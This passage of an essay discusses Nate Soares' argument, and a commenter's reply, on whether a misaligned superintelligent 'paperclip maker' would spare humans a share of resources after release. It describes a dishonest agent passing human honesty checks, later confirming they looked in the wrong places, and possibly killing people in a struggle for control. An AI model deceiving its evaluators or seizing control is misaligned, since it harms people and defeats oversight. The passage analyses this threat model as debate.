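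Releasing the paperclip maker differs from the $10 game, although in both cases people act without being able to foresee the details. When the person in the game writes 9, her demand stands, and the agent can get its dollar only by giving way. Her ignorance helps her because the agent still needs something from her. When people release the paperclip maker, they give up what they had to bargain with.

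In the main reply to Soares, a commenter on his essay accepts his argument about half the universe but not about very small shares. The commenter thinks that an agent with the wrong aims is still somewhat likely to spend between a millionth and a trillionth of its resources on what living people want. Even that share of the universe would be enormous by human standards. The commenter also thinks the agent might kill a great many people anyway, for example in a conflict over control.

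In the earlier calculation, an agent that would give up a share f does better by keeping the bargain when (1 − f) × *a* is greater than *b*, so a smaller share requires less accurate human judgement. If f is one in a million, people would need to be only about a millionth more likely to release an honest agent than a dishonest one. It seems hard to rule out that human judgement is at least that good.

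Soares thinks that a sufficiently capable agent could be sure that people had failed to judge its honesty. After its release, it could study what they had examined and see that they had looked in the wrong places. He thinks the agent would refuse to give up a single star system only if it were about as confident as 75 coin tosses' worth of evidence would make it, or odds of roughly 4 × 10²² to one, and he expects that it could reach that confidence. If he is right, people's slight general ability to tell honest agents from dishonest ones won't help them, because the agent can find out whether that ability worked in its own case.

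The commenter also thinks that someone else, such as another civilization, might offer the agent resources to spare people. Soares allows that aliens might buy stored copies of human minds and give them somewhere to live, and the commenter regards concessions like this as close to agreement. But the agent would then be dealing with partners who could predict it and had something to offer. People would survive because the aliens were kind and had bargaining power, not because people shared a decision theory with the agent.
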